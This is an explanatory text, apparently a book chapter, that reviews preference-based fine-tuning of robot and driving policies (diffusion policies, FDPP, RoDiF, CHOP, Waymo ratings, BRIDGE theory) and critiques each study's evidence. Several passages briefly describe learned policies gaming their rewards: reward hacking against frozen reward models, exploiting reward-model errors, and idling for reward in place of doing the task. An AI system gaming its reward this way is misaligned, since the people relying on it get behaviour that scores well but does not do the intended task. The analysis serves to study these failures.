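A Unitree G1 humanoid had to pack an object into a box, insert a bottle into a cup carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. The team first cloned two hours of demonstrations per task. People then looked at 100 pairs of recordings, drawn from the demonstrations and the cloned policy's attempts, and chose the recording in each pair that better accomplished the task.

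A hundred answers are too few to train a detailed reward model from scratch. A vision-language model therefore generated several sequences of step-by-step scores for each recording. The software kept the sequences whose totals best matched the human choices and used them to train a reward model, so people didn't have to score any steps themselves.

The next part does not need matching starts. The software cuts the robot's attempts into chunks, finds other chunks that began from similar-looking camera images, and compares their scores over a short period. Chunks in the top 30% are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". A clumsy recovery from a bad position can therefore count as positive if it scores better than most other movements from similar positions. The service clones all the chunks with their labels attached, and when the robot is working, the software always requests "positive"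 movements.

Each of the two cycles used 100 attempts per task, or 600 in all. The success rate rose to nearly 100%, and training on the labelled chunks worked better than cloning only the top-scoring 30% of attempts. The same procedure also improved π0.5, but its final success rate was much lower.

People compared only the demonstrations and the first clone's attempts, and the reward model stayed fixed after that. The kind of reward hacking seen with frozen reward models in Atari was less likely here, because the humanoid could only imitate movements that it or an operator had already made. Judging the 100 comparisons took this team little work next to running 600 attempts on a real humanoid.

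## Diffusion policies: adjusting how a robot does a task it already knows

Most of the robots in the last section had to learn to finish their tasks more often, but a robot can also finish a task in a way its user dislikes. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that had learned from several operators how to pick up a bag of chips. It often squeezed the middle of the bag, but the user wanted it to hold the edge. Preference training should change the grip without making the arm drop the bag more often. Researchers have tried this on diffusion policies, a type of cloned policy that can learn several ways of doing the same task.

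### From random numbers to a movement

Suppose half the demonstrators steer a gripper left of an obstacle and half steer it right. A policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width learns to minimise the squared distance from the demonstrated actions, so it averages the two directions and hits the obstacle.

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise instead. During training, the software adds a random amount of noise to a demonstrated movement, usually several steps long. The network predicts the noise from the noisy movement and the robot's observation, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. The policy then acts as follows.

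1. Draw as many random numbers as the movement needs.
2. Estimate how much of them is noise, given the current observation.
3. Remove part of that noise and usually add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then carry out the result.

If −1 means left and 1 means right, a random start of 0.4 might move to 0.6, then 0.9, and end near 1. A start of −0.3 would more likely end near −1. Few starts end near 0, because no demonstrator went straight ahead.

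Preference methods need the probability of the finished movement, either to reinforce it or to compare it with the reference policy's. Each denoising step follows a bell curve, so its probability density is easy to calculate. But many different chains of intermediate numbers can lead to the same movement, and its density is an integral over all of them:

π(a⁰ | o) = ∫ p(a^K) · p(a^{K−1} | a^K, o) · … · p(a⁰ | a¹, o) da¹ … da^K

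Here a^K is the initial noise and a⁰ is the finished movement. If a movement has 16 steps of two numbers each and the policy denoises it 20 times, the integral is over 640 variables. This integral has no simple formula because every factor after the first contains the network.

### Two ways to avoid the integral

Software can record the chain of denoising steps that produced a movement. The probability of that one chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so reinforcement learning can treat each step as a decision. Only the last step receives a reward, and the REINFORCE rule from *Bleeding Edge* then reinforces every step in the chain in proportion to that reward.

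Other methods use the denoising error. A standard result gives a lower bound on the log probability of a movement, and the bound rises as the network gets better at removing noise from it. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, build a direct preference loss from these errors:

loss = −log σ( ρ (e⁻ − e⁺) )

where e⁺ and e⁻ are the squared errors on the preferred and rejected segments, and ρ sets the scale. With ρ at 10 and errors of 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.05. If the errors were the other way round, it would be 3.05. RPRO used a similar stand-in for its flow-matching models.

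The lower bound alone doesn't justify this loss, because direct fitting subtracts the rejected segment's log probability, and subtracting a lower bound gives an upper bound. Shan and colleagues therefore also assume that the policy's denoising closely mirrors the process that added the noise. This assumption is reasonable for a well-trained clone but less so as preference training changes the policy. To limit that change, they use a KL penalty with the two policies swapped from their usual order, which in practice means continuing to clone the original data.

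### FDPP: a reward for one feature of the task

In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) treat denoising steps as decisions and learn a separate reward model. All their experiments ran in simulation. They cloned a diffusion policy from human demonstrations of each task and recorded its attempts. For each preference, a human annotator compared 1,024 pairs of single moments from those attempts. At three to five seconds per comparison, the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, labeling for one preference would take between 50 and 85 minutes.

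In the Push-T task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the annotator preferred moments when the disc was outside a forbidden area. In the other task, a simulated Panda arm stacks a red block on a green one. In one experiment the annotator preferred the blocks' centres to be close together horizontally, and in another the annotator preferred the blocks to face the same way. A program could have measured all three features, so these labels were probably more consistent than labels for "place it carefully" would be. A single moment can't show speed, so an annotator would need clips to judge how gently the robot moves.

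The reward for a movement is the sum of the learned scores for the positions it leads to. Chen and colleagues used this reward to train the policy with PPO, which is similar to REINFORCE but more stable.

| Preference | Feature before | Feature after | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the area (attempts that did) | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 58 | 120 |
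| Centre the blocks (final distance) | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% | 122 | 131 |
| Line up the blocks (final angle) | 33° | 21° | 88% | 96% | 122 | 118 |

The figures in the first row are presumably the share of attempts that stayed out of the forbidden area. The paper's text describes them as the share that entered it, but that would mean training had the opposite of the intended effect.

Chen and colleagues attribute the changes in success rate to how well each preference fits the task. A centred, well-aligned block is less likely to fall off, whereas avoiding part of the table forces the disc to take a longer route. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each policy was tested 50 times, and with that few attempts chance could explain any of the changes.

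The longer Push-T attempts are a clearer drawback. The task allowed 200 steps, so a policy that needed 120 on average still had time to finish. With a limit of 100 steps, its success rate would probably have fallen much further. The reward may also have encouraged delay, because moving around on the preferred side of the table earns as much reward as pushing the block.

### How the KL penalty protects the original task

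FDPP's Push-T reward scores only the disc's position. It omits the original goal of getting the block onto the target, so only the KL penalty against the clone preserves that skill. Suppose the clone has three options, and the reward model slightly overrates an idle spot far from the forbidden area. The table uses invented numbers to show the best one-step policy, whose probabilities are proportional to π₀ · exp(r / β).

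| Option | Clone | Score | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through the forbidden area | 90% | −1 | 77% | 14% | 0% |
| Push by another route | 9.9% | 1 | 23% | 84% | 40% |
| Stay in the idle spot | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.3% | 2% | 60% |

With a heavy penalty, the policy stays in the forbidden area most of the time, and with a light one it can stop pushing altogether. With a moderate penalty, it changes its route and keeps pushing.

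Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Push-T when they tried weights from 0 to 0.5. The largest weights barely changed the clone's behaviour, and the smallest significantly reduced success. The weight's effect was less regular in the stacking tasks. A developer therefore has to test several weights and measure success separately, because the learned reward can't be used to detect that the policy has stopped doing the task.

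Calculating the penalty exactly would require the same integral as before. Chen and colleagues instead use the sum of the KL divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is never smaller than the divergence between the finished movements. This sum can therefore penalize a change in the denoising chain that makes no difference to what the robot does.

### RoDiF: letting the policy disagree with some labels

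Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, fit the policy directly to preferences and treat the whole denoising chain as one action. The policy's implied score for a movement is

β Σ log[ p(a^{k−1} | a^k, o) / p₀(a^{k−1} | a^k, o) ], summed over the denoising steps

where p₀ belongs to the clone. The software needs the recorded chain, so it can use the diffusion policy's own attempts but not a person's demonstrations, which have no chain.

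Let g be the score of a movement in the preferred attempt minus the score of the movement at the same time step in the rejected one. The ordinary direct loss sums −log σ(g) over all time steps. This assumes that every movement in the preferred attempt was better than its counterpart, and step-level labels of this kind were too noisy in GRAPE. The derivation also assumes that both movements start from the same situation, which stops being true once the attempts diverge.

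To handle wrong labels, Vatsa and colleagues treat each comparison as a test, which the policy passes if g is positive. The policy the user wants passes every test if all the labels are right, but a single wrong label makes it fail one, so a search for a policy that passes every test would reject it. RoDiF only requires the policy to pass a share 1 − γ of the tests, where γ is the developer's upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. For example, if γ is one third and there are three labels, the policy needs to pass only two tests.

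A strict pass or fail gives training no slope to follow, so σ(g) serves as a partial vote. Leaving out a scaling factor close to 1, the loss for N tests is

loss = −log σ( Σ σ(g) − (1 − γ)N )

This limits the harm from wrong labels in two ways. While the policy is below the required number of votes, a label that strongly contradicts it has little influence:

| g | Push under the ordinary loss | Push under RoDiF |
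|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Under the ordinary loss, the labels that most contradict the policy have the most influence on training, and they are often wrong. RoDiF's vote suppresses such labels, but it also suppresses a correct label if the clone strongly favours the wrong behaviour.

The outer σ also ends training early. With 1,000 tests and γ at 0.3, the policy needs 700 votes. The outer σ leaves the push almost at full strength at 690 votes but close to zero at 710, so training never forces the policy to satisfy the last 300 tests.

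### RoDiF with up to 30% wrong labels

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF only in simulation, on five tasks. They collected attempts that showed the preferred behaviour and others that didn't, then paired every attempt in one group with every attempt in the other. This gave between 400 and 2,500 pairs per task, and the software reversed the labels on a random share of them. The researchers call these labels human preferences, although nobody compared the attempts pair by pair.

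In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attempts that showed the preferred behaviour, and the second is the percentage that succeeded.

| Task and preferred behaviour | Clone | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, passing on the left | 20 / 78 | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| Push two blocks, in a chosen order | 20 / 58 | 68 / 53 | 75 / 56 | 66 / 54 |
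| Sort two blocks, red first | 23 / 82 | 38 / 84 | 34 / 79 | 33 / 84 |
| Align a hollow box, pushing from inside | 82 / 5 | 90 / 12 | 89 / 8 | 86 / 8 |
| Stack three blocks, in a chosen order | 26 / 23 | 52 / 29 | 43 / 25 | 41 / 27 |

The preferred behaviour became more common in every task and at every error rate, though in sorting it still occurred less than half the time. Wrong labels had little effect on obstacle avoidance but hurt block stacking more. The paper also charts results at a 40% error rate. The ordinary loss did about as well as RoDiF when all labels were right but got worse faster as errors increased.

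On the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues also compared RoDiF with three direct losses from language-model research. With 30% of labels wrong, the policy passed on the left in 84% of attempts with RoDiF, 71% with CPO, 58% with IPO and 21% with SimPO. CPO had reached only 69% with perfect labels, so the wrong labels didn't lower its rate. They suggest that CPO's cloning term held the policy back, and that term may also have protected it from the errors.

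Randomly reversed labels are easy to correct. In the obstacle task, each of 20 preferred attempts is compared with the same 20 rejected ones. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a preferred attempt still wins about 14 of its 20 comparisons, so a developer could sort the attempts into the right groups by counting wins. But a person who misunderstands the task makes the same mistake repeatedly, and counting wins wouldn't reveal it.

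For obstacle avoidance and pushing, Vatsa and colleagues also chose γ to suit the known error rate, using 0.3 when 20% of labels were wrong, for example. A developer with real labels doesn't know that rate, so the other three tasks, where γ stayed at 0.45 throughout, are a fairer test.

Vatsa and colleagues conclude that success rose slightly, but in pushing it fell by two to five points at every error rate, and in sorting it fell at one of the three error rates. These changes are small, and each evaluation had only 20 to 100 attempts. Box alignment is a weak test of whether the policy kept a skill, because the clone succeeded only 5% of the time.

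Success improved most in obstacle avoidance, by 6 to 10 points. The preferred attempts may have been successful ones, in which case the policy would have learned from the labels to reach the finish as well as to pass on the left.

Separate averages also don't show how often an attempt both succeeded and was done in the preferred way. With perfect labels, pushing succeeded in 53% of attempts and followed the chosen order in 68%. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least 21% did both, compared with at most 20% for the clone. For stacking, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero.

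### Preferences on physical robots

Tian and colleagues tested three preferences on a physical Franka arm: lifting a cup by its handle, holding a bag of chips by its edge, and picking up a fork by its handle before placing it gently in a bowl. They cloned a diffusion policy from 100 varied demonstrations per task, and the user ranked 20 sets of its attempts.

A reward model trained on those rankings then labelled 200 more comparisons for direct fitting. The model scores a video by how closely its frames match those of a preferred video. The human rankings only adjust how the network represents images, so that it ignores differences that don't matter to the user.

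The same user graded the final policies in 15 set-ups per task. The share of good attempts rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for the cup, from 0.4 to 0.7 for the chips and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the fork. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 20 rankings led to shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively. Fitting directly to 100 hand-labelled rankings gave 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7.

These scores may exaggerate the change in the policy itself. For each attempt, the software drew 100 possible movements, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. If a type rises from 45% to 55% of the movements drawn, the robot can switch from never using it to always using it. Tian and colleagues also don't report a separate success rate, so readers can't distinguish a good grip followed by a failed lift from a bad grip.

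In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) had two physical robot arms fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. Their policies first learned to imitate 100 demonstrations of one style. The preferred examples were 60 demonstrations of a second style, and the rejected examples were 60 of a third, so nobody ranked the policy's own attempts. The losses used denoising errors.

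A fold scored 1 if the robot completed every step in the preferred style, with partial credit for some of the steps. Over the nine combinations, a plain diffusion policy cloned from the preferred demonstrations averaged 0.56. The ordinary direct loss averaged 0.55 and did worse than cloning on four of the nine. RKO, the paper's method, averaged 0.69. It labels each example good or bad, as Action Preference Optimization does, and gives extra weight to good and bad examples that look alike. The individual results vary widely, with only ten runs per combination, but RKO's average lead over cloning is probably real.

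However, the score combines style with skill. A neat fold in the wrong style loses marks just as a dropped sleeve does, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the robot became better or worse at handling cloth.

The evidence that a robot still succeeds when it does a task in a different manner therefore comes from simulation, and those tests could have missed a moderate drop in the success rate. If two policies each succeeded in 88% of their attempts, a developer would need about 325 attempts with each to rule out a five-point drop with 95% confidence. At 80 seconds per attempt, including the reset, those 650 attempts would take a physical arm more than 14 hours.

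## Mobile robots and cars: ranking alternative paths for the same scene

Someone has to put the objects back between a robot arm's attempts so that the attempts can be compared. A corridor scene is harder to reset because the pedestrians who were in the robot's way have walked off. Navigation researchers therefore take one recorded camera image, draw several paths the robot could have followed from there, and ask people which is best.

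All the paths start in the same place, at the same moment and with the same people nearby, so the judge compares only the paths. The sessions in DeepMind's playroom differed too much to be compared this way. Nobody has to run the robot to get these comparisons, and a single recording can supply thousands of them.

The drawback is that at most one of the paths was ever followed, so the judge has to predict what would have happened on the others. A judge who wants the robot to pass a pedestrian on the left is guessing where the pedestrian will walk next, and she might have stepped left herself when she saw the robot coming. A video of a rollout would show any collision, but here a wrong prediction goes into the data as an ordinary preference label.

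### Four paths for each image

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It uses SCAND, a collection of recordings in which people steered robots among pedestrians. The steering contains joystick noise, delays and poor decisions, which a cloned policy would copy.

For each of 187,920 images, the software assembled four short paths. One was the path the robot had taken, and two were copies turned to the left and to the right. For the fourth, an annotator said whether the robot should keep further left, further right or neither, and the software drew a longer or shorter path based on the answer. Annotators then compared pairs of paths drawn over the camera image and picked the safer or more appropriate one. They could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", but the team left those answers out of training.

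The four paths for each image make six pairs, which gives the 1,127,520 comparisons that the paper reports. This must be the total before any were left out. Eight people judged the paths, two for each image. If both judged every pair, the work would have taken about 3,000 hours at the Atari team's estimate of 750 labels per hour.

The two annotators agreed 79.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72. If they had chosen between only two answers and used each equally often, 79.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.59, so the figures probably cover all four answers. That would mean a substantial share of the comparisons had no winner.

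Many of the images also show nearly the same moment, because they come from 124 recordings, with about 1,500 images per recording. A million labels from these recordings contain much less information than a million labels from different places would.

None of the four paths came from the policies the team later trained. People therefore judged turned and stretched copies of an operator's path, and the policy's own mistakes may look quite different. *CREStE* (2025), an earlier navigation project, chose its questions more selectively. It planned paths with the current learned reward, looked for scenes where those paths matched human preferences poorly, and asked an operator to mark the bad options among several alternatives in them. It then retrained the reward and repeated the process.

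### Copying the winner or following a learned reward

Seneviratne and colleagues used the labels to adjust three pretrained navigation policies, GNM, ViNT and OmniVLA. Each takes camera images and a goal and outputs a short series of points for the robot to follow.

The simpler method continues cloning, but for each image the target is the path that won the most comparisons instead of the recorded one. The loss is the squared distance between the target and the policy's path. Ties go first to the path drawn from the annotator's hint, then to the recorded path. This method ignores how the three losing paths compared with each other.

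The second method fits a reward model to all the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model scores an image and a path together, and for each point on the path it looks up the parts of the image that matter there. On recordings kept out of training, it agreed with the annotators' choices 83% of the time. The team then froze it and trained the policy with this loss (leaving out a constant):

loss = −R(I, τ) + β · d(τ, τ₀)

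Here R is the learned score for path τ on image I, τ₀ is the path the reference policy would have chosen, and d is half the average squared distance between corresponding points on the two paths. For policies that output bell curves of equal fixed width, d is proportional to the KL divergence, so it serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

Suppose the score rises by 0.4 for every metre that the whole path shifts left, away from a wall. The penalty for a shift of s metres is β · s²/2, so the best shift is 0.4/β. The path moves 40 cm when β is 1 and 2 m when β is 0.2. In a narrow corridor, a 2 m shift could put the robot into the opposite wall if the reward model is wrong about paths that far left.

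Training needs no rollouts, because the software can calculate how moving each point on the path would change the score. This is fast, but it also lets the policy easily exploit errors in the frozen reward model.

### Results on recordings and on a walking robot

The team tested each policy on 25 held-out recordings, then on a four-legged robot, the Ghost Robotics Vision60. On the recordings, a predicted path counts as a near-collision if it comes within a robot's width of an obstacle, as measured by a laser scanner. The robot had to get past approaching pedestrians in an open room, a glass-walled corridor and a narrow passage between desks, with five runs in each place. The software that steered it along the path had no obstacle avoidance of its own. The last two columns of the table combine results from the three places.

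| Policy | Trained on | Near-collisions in recordings | Distance from preferred path | Robot runs that reached the goal | Collisions or interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | Recorded path | 5,529 | 1.95 m | 3 of 15 | 1.20 |
| GNM | Winning path | 2,219 | 0.81 m | 8 of 15 | 0.53 |
| GNM | Learned reward | 2,156 | 0.80 m | 9 of 15 | 0.50 |
| ViNT | Recorded path | 5,192 | 1.81 m | 2 of 15 | 0.93 |
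| ViNT | Winning path | 3,848 | 1.32 m | 3 of 15 | 1.00 |
| ViNT | Learned reward | 3,497 | 0.89 m | 4 of 15 | 0.00 |
| OmniVLA | Recorded path | 2,453 | 0.63 m | 4 of 15 | 0.73 |
| OmniVLA | Winning path | 897 | 0.32 m | 11 of 15 | 0.07 |
| OmniVLA | Learned reward | 845 | 0.31 m | 12 of 15 | 0.13 |

Across the three policies, near-collisions in the recordings fell by an average of 49.7% with the winning path and 53.1% with the learned reward. On the robot, the policies trained on the recorded path reached the goal in 9 of 45 runs, compared with 22 for the winning path and 25 for the learned reward. The gain over the recorded path is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-run difference between the other two methods is weak evidence that the learned reward is better.

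The robot tests of ViNT were worth doing because improvements in the recordings didn't always carry over to the robot. After training on the winning path, ViNT had 26% fewer near-collisions in the recordings but slightly more collisions and interventions on the robot than before. With the learned reward, it had no collisions or interventions on the robot, but it still failed to reach the goal in 11 of 15 runs.

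The exact figures may not be reliable. An earlier version of the paper gives the same offline baseline figures but describes them as results for the pretrained policies, before any training on SCAND. If that is correct, some of the offline gain may come from adapting to SCAND's robots and cameras, which training on the recorded paths would also have achieved. Some entries for the robot also can't be right. In the open room, OmniVLA with the learned reward reportedly reached the goal in 40% of runs but completed only 20% of the route on average. Two complete runs out of five would alone bring that average to about 40%.

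### How Waymo scores a car's path

Drawing alternative paths is even more attractive for cars, because testing a bad swerve on the road could be dangerous. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo of rare situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. For 479 of the recordings, the dataset includes human ratings of three possible paths over the next five seconds.

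An existing prediction model proposes up to 64 paths, software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones, and a trained rater selects three, at least one of which must be good. Each selected path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if several faults coincide. Raters can play the recording forward and see where everyone went, so they guess less than CHOP's annotators, who saw a single image. But the other drivers in the recording were reacting to the car's real path, not to the one being rated.

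Researchers can then score any planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, without asking the raters again. The Rater Feedback Score gives the planner's path the rating of a nearby rated path. At speeds above about 40 km/h, "nearby" means within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. Outside those limits, the rating s shrinks to

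s · 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the distance divided by the limit, taking whichever direction is worse. If the rated path has 9 points and the planner is 1.2 m to one side of it throughout, it gets 5.7 at three seconds and 9 at five, for an average of 7.3. With several rated paths, the highest result counts.

However, no path scores below 4. If the raters saw no similar path, a swerve into a cyclist and a sensible stop both get 4. The score measures how close the planner's path is to paths that people liked, which is a weaker measure than a human judgement of the planner's own path.

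### Training planners on the ratings

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used this score as a reward. They first trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo. The model then proposed eight paths for each of the 479 rated scenes, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In this second stage, a formula ranked the policy's own paths, using ratings that people had given to another model's paths. When all eight paths score 4, the formula doesn't favor any of them.

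The planner came first in the 2025 challenge, after its score on Waymo's test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99. The clone alone outscored every other team's entry, so most of the performance came from imitation. The test used the same score that training had maximised, and no car drove the planned paths.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026, in work with Waymo) replaced the human raters with a vision-language model during training. A cloned planner proposed 12 paths for each scene, and the vision-language model picked the best after each was drawn on a map. Pairing the winner with each of the others gave 11 pairs for direct preference fitting. Human ratings were used only for testing, and the planner's score on them rose by 11.94%. It also beat a planner cloned from the paths that people had rated highest. The paths compared in training were again the policy's own, and the gain was again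 measured only on recordings.

### Li Auto's "aggressive" driving style

The carmaker Li Auto wanted a planner with a particular style, one that overtakes a slow cyclist instead of following behind. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, TrajHF, as learning from human feedback. It mentions rankings of paths as one form of feedback, but the training used none. The researchers searched records of drivers taking over from the car, with reasons such as "too conservative", to find the kinds of situation where style matters. They then built a training set of 3,835 clips of aggressive human driving from such situations.

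A diffusion planner proposed eight paths for each scene and received a higher reward for paths closer to the one the human driver took. A small cloning term kept the planner near its original behaviour. This method is imitation with a reinforcement-learning loss. Its reward may be a poor stand-in for human judgement, since *WOD-E2E* found only a mild correlation between a planner's distance from the recorded path and its rating-based score.

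People did compare the planner's own paths in the test. Five professional annotators, who didn't know which planner had produced which path, judged 199 scenes where the original planner had clearly missed the desired style. They found the tuned planner's path at least as good as the original's in 75% of scenes, compared with 65% for a planner that had been cloned further on the same clips. But ties count as successes, so an unchanged planner would score 100%. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators preferred the tuned planner's path.

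The average distance from the human's path also fell, from 1.49 to 1.12 on the aggressive test clips. This was partly because the planner's proposals became more alike. The closest proposal in each set was slightly further from the human's path than before, which suggests the planner had dropped some useful options.

*DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF for adjusting style without explicitly considering safety. Li and colleagues do report a top score on NavSim, a benchmark that checks for collisions and progress. But they got that score with a version of the planner trained without any of Li Auto's clips, so it can't show that the aggressive planner is safe.

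### Whether the car drives better

The driving results so far are from open-loop tests, in which the planner proposes a path for a recorded moment and the test ends there. In a closed-loop test, such as CHOP's runs with the walking robot, the robot or car follows the path and the planner has to continue from wherever it ends up. Xu, Lin and colleagues chose open-loop testing because simulating realistic camera images would have required too many resources.

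Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, point out that a path can score well in an open-loop test because it is close to the recorded one, yet still stall the car, put it in conflict with other traffic or make it brake abruptly. They left a planner unchanged and added software that refined its paths, checked them for predicted collisions and controlled the braking. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and the share of the route completed rose from 56% to 72%. An open-loop test of the planner alone would not have shown any of these improvements.

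*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) tested a planner in closed-loop simulation after training it partly on Waymo's ratings. Over 916 scenarios, the car left the road about half as often after this training. The reward came from the Rater Feedback Score on the 479 rated scenes. Programs scored the other 30,000 training scenes, which had no human ratings, by rules about collisions and progress or by distance from the recorded path, so the human ratings may have contributed little to keeping the car on the road.

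## How many demonstrations and comparisons are needed

The projects described so far used between 15 and several million preference pairs, which gives little guidance for a new task. With a theory, researchers could work out in advance how many demonstrations and comparisons are enough, and how much adding to one reduces the need for the other. Macuglia and colleagues present their theory as the first for the two-stage method. Their algorithm, BRIDGE (Bounded Regret with Imitation Data and Guided Exploration), uses the demonstrations to limit the policies that the judge has to compare.

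### Regret and Hellinger distance

The theory describes a small, finite world with S states and A actions, where each attempt lasts H steps. In each round, the algorithm picks two policies and runs each once, and a judge says which attempt was better. The regret of a round is the expected score of the best policy minus the average expected score of the two policies that ran. If the best policy scores 10 on average and the two that ran score 8 and 9, the regret is 1.5. The total regret is the sum over K comparisons. It counts every poor attempt during training, which suits a robot that can break things while it learns.

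The Hellinger distance D measures how differently two policies behave over whole attempts. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities that the two policies produce trajectory τ, then

D² = 1 − Σ √( P(τ) · Q(τ) ), over all trajectories τ

The sum is 1 if the policies behave identically and 0 if they have no trajectory in common, so D runs from 0 to 1. (Some textbooks scale D to run from 0 to √2.) When neither policy acts at random, D² is the probability that an attempt reaches a state where the two would act differently. Suppose two policies for setting down a cup differ only when the cup arrives tilted, which happens in 4% of attempts. Then D² is 0.04 and D is 0.2.

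### The three steps of BRIDGE

BRIDGE first clones the demonstrations with the usual log loss. It also estimates the dynamics, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, by counting transitions in the demonstrations. If a push in a certain state moved the cup in 70 of 100 recorded cases, the estimated probability is 0.7.

Next, it draws a set around the clone, containing every policy whose Hellinger distance from the clone is at most

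radius = a/√n + (b/√n) · ( 1 + √( H · (1 + 2a/(γ√n)) ) )

where n is the number of demonstrations and

a = √( 4S · log(2A/δ) ), b = √( 4S²A · log(2nH/δ) )

The set contains the demonstrator's policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The term with *a* alone allows for errors in the clone, and the rest allows for errors in the estimated dynamics. The symbol γ stands for the smallest nonzero probability of any combination of state, action and time step under the demonstrator's policy.

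BRIDGE then collects comparisons, using only policies from this set. It assumes that the judge scores each attempt by a weighted sum of known features, such as its duration and the speed at contact, and chooses between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry model. Only the weights are unknown. After each answer, the algorithm refits the weights and drops policies that can no longer be the best. From the rest, it picks the most informative pair, the one whose features differ most in the directions where the weights are still uncertain. A bonus favours policies that visit parts of the world with few recordings.

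### The regret bound

With high probability, the total regret is at most of the order of

√K · √log(1 + K/n) + √K / √(nγ)

The first term is the regret from trying policies that may be poor in order to learn what the judge wants. The second is the regret from not knowing the dynamics. Both contain √K, the usual rate for learning from comparisons alone. With a fixed set of demonstrations and many comparisons, the average regret per comparison therefore falls roughly as 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

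The demonstrations help because all the policies in the set behave alike. No two can differ much in their features, so none can be much worse than another. The table shows both terms for 1,000 comparisons and γ = 0.1. The formula leaves out constants, which differ between the terms, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Demonstrations | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.9 | 31.6 |
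| 1,000 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| 16,000 | 7.8 | 0.8 |

The first hundredfold increase in demonstrations cuts the first term by only about 60%. Once demonstrations outnumber comparisons, quadrupling them roughly halves it.

The full bound in the paper's appendix is less favourable. Its slowest terms shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes sixteen times as many demonstrations. The constants also include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. This factor is about 150 if scores can reach 5 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The appendix suggests that regret could stop growing when the dynamics are known, but the proof of that result loses a factor of √K.

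### Half a million demonstrations for ten states

Because the Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, a set with a radius of 1 or more contains every policy, and the demonstrations have ruled nothing out. Take a tiny task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and allow a 5% chance of failure. Then a is 14.2 and, with about half a million demonstrations, b is about 175. Leaving out the term in γ, the radius is

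(14.2 + 175 · (1 + √10)) / √n = 743/√n

which falls below 1 at about 550,000 demonstrations. The theorem also uses a constant of 4 inside a and b where the results behind it have 6. With 6, the requirement rises to about 850,000.

The term in γ raises the requirement further. If γ, the probability of the rarest thing the demonstrator does, is 0.1, about 700,000 demonstrations are needed. At 0.01 the number is 1.5 million, and at 0.001 it is 5.4 million. Quadrupling the demonstrations still roughly halves the radius. With γ at 0.1, going from 700,000 to 2.8 million reduces it from 1 to 0.49. The smaller set still includes policies that depart from the clone in almost a quarter of attempts.

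Nearly all of this cost comes from estimating the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, as in a simulator, the paper's radius for the same task is

√( 6S · log(A/δ) / n ) = √(263/n)

so 264 demonstrations bring it below 1. That is within the range that real projects collect. With unknown dynamics the requirement grows with the square of the number of states, and 20 states instead of 10 would take about 2.4 million demonstrations before the term in γ. Dividing each of a robot arm's six joint angles into ten positions already gives a million states.

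The theorem guarantees that a certain number of demonstrations is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough, so a developer can't use it to decide how many to record. The direction of the effect is more useful, though even that depends on the assumptions.

### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that no policy suits the judge better than the demonstrator's, so the set only has to contain the demonstrator's policy and may not contain a better one. Suppose a better policy acts differently from the demonstrator in 25% of attempts, which puts it at a distance of 0.5. With few demonstrations, the set is wide enough to include it. As demonstrations accumulate, the set narrows around the demonstrator's policy and excludes the better one, and no later comparison can restore it. In Enduro, where the trained policy far surpassed a weak demonstrator, such a set could have excluded the improvement.

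The features must also be known, and they must capture what the judge cares about. Macuglia and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose reward includes a penalty for large motor commands. One set of features was the average state and action over the attempt. An arm that jerks left and then right with equal force has an average command of zero, as does an arm that stays still, so these features can't distinguish a jerky attempt from a smooth one. Features close to the true reward worked much better, but someone who knows the reward well enough to write them down has little need for a judge.

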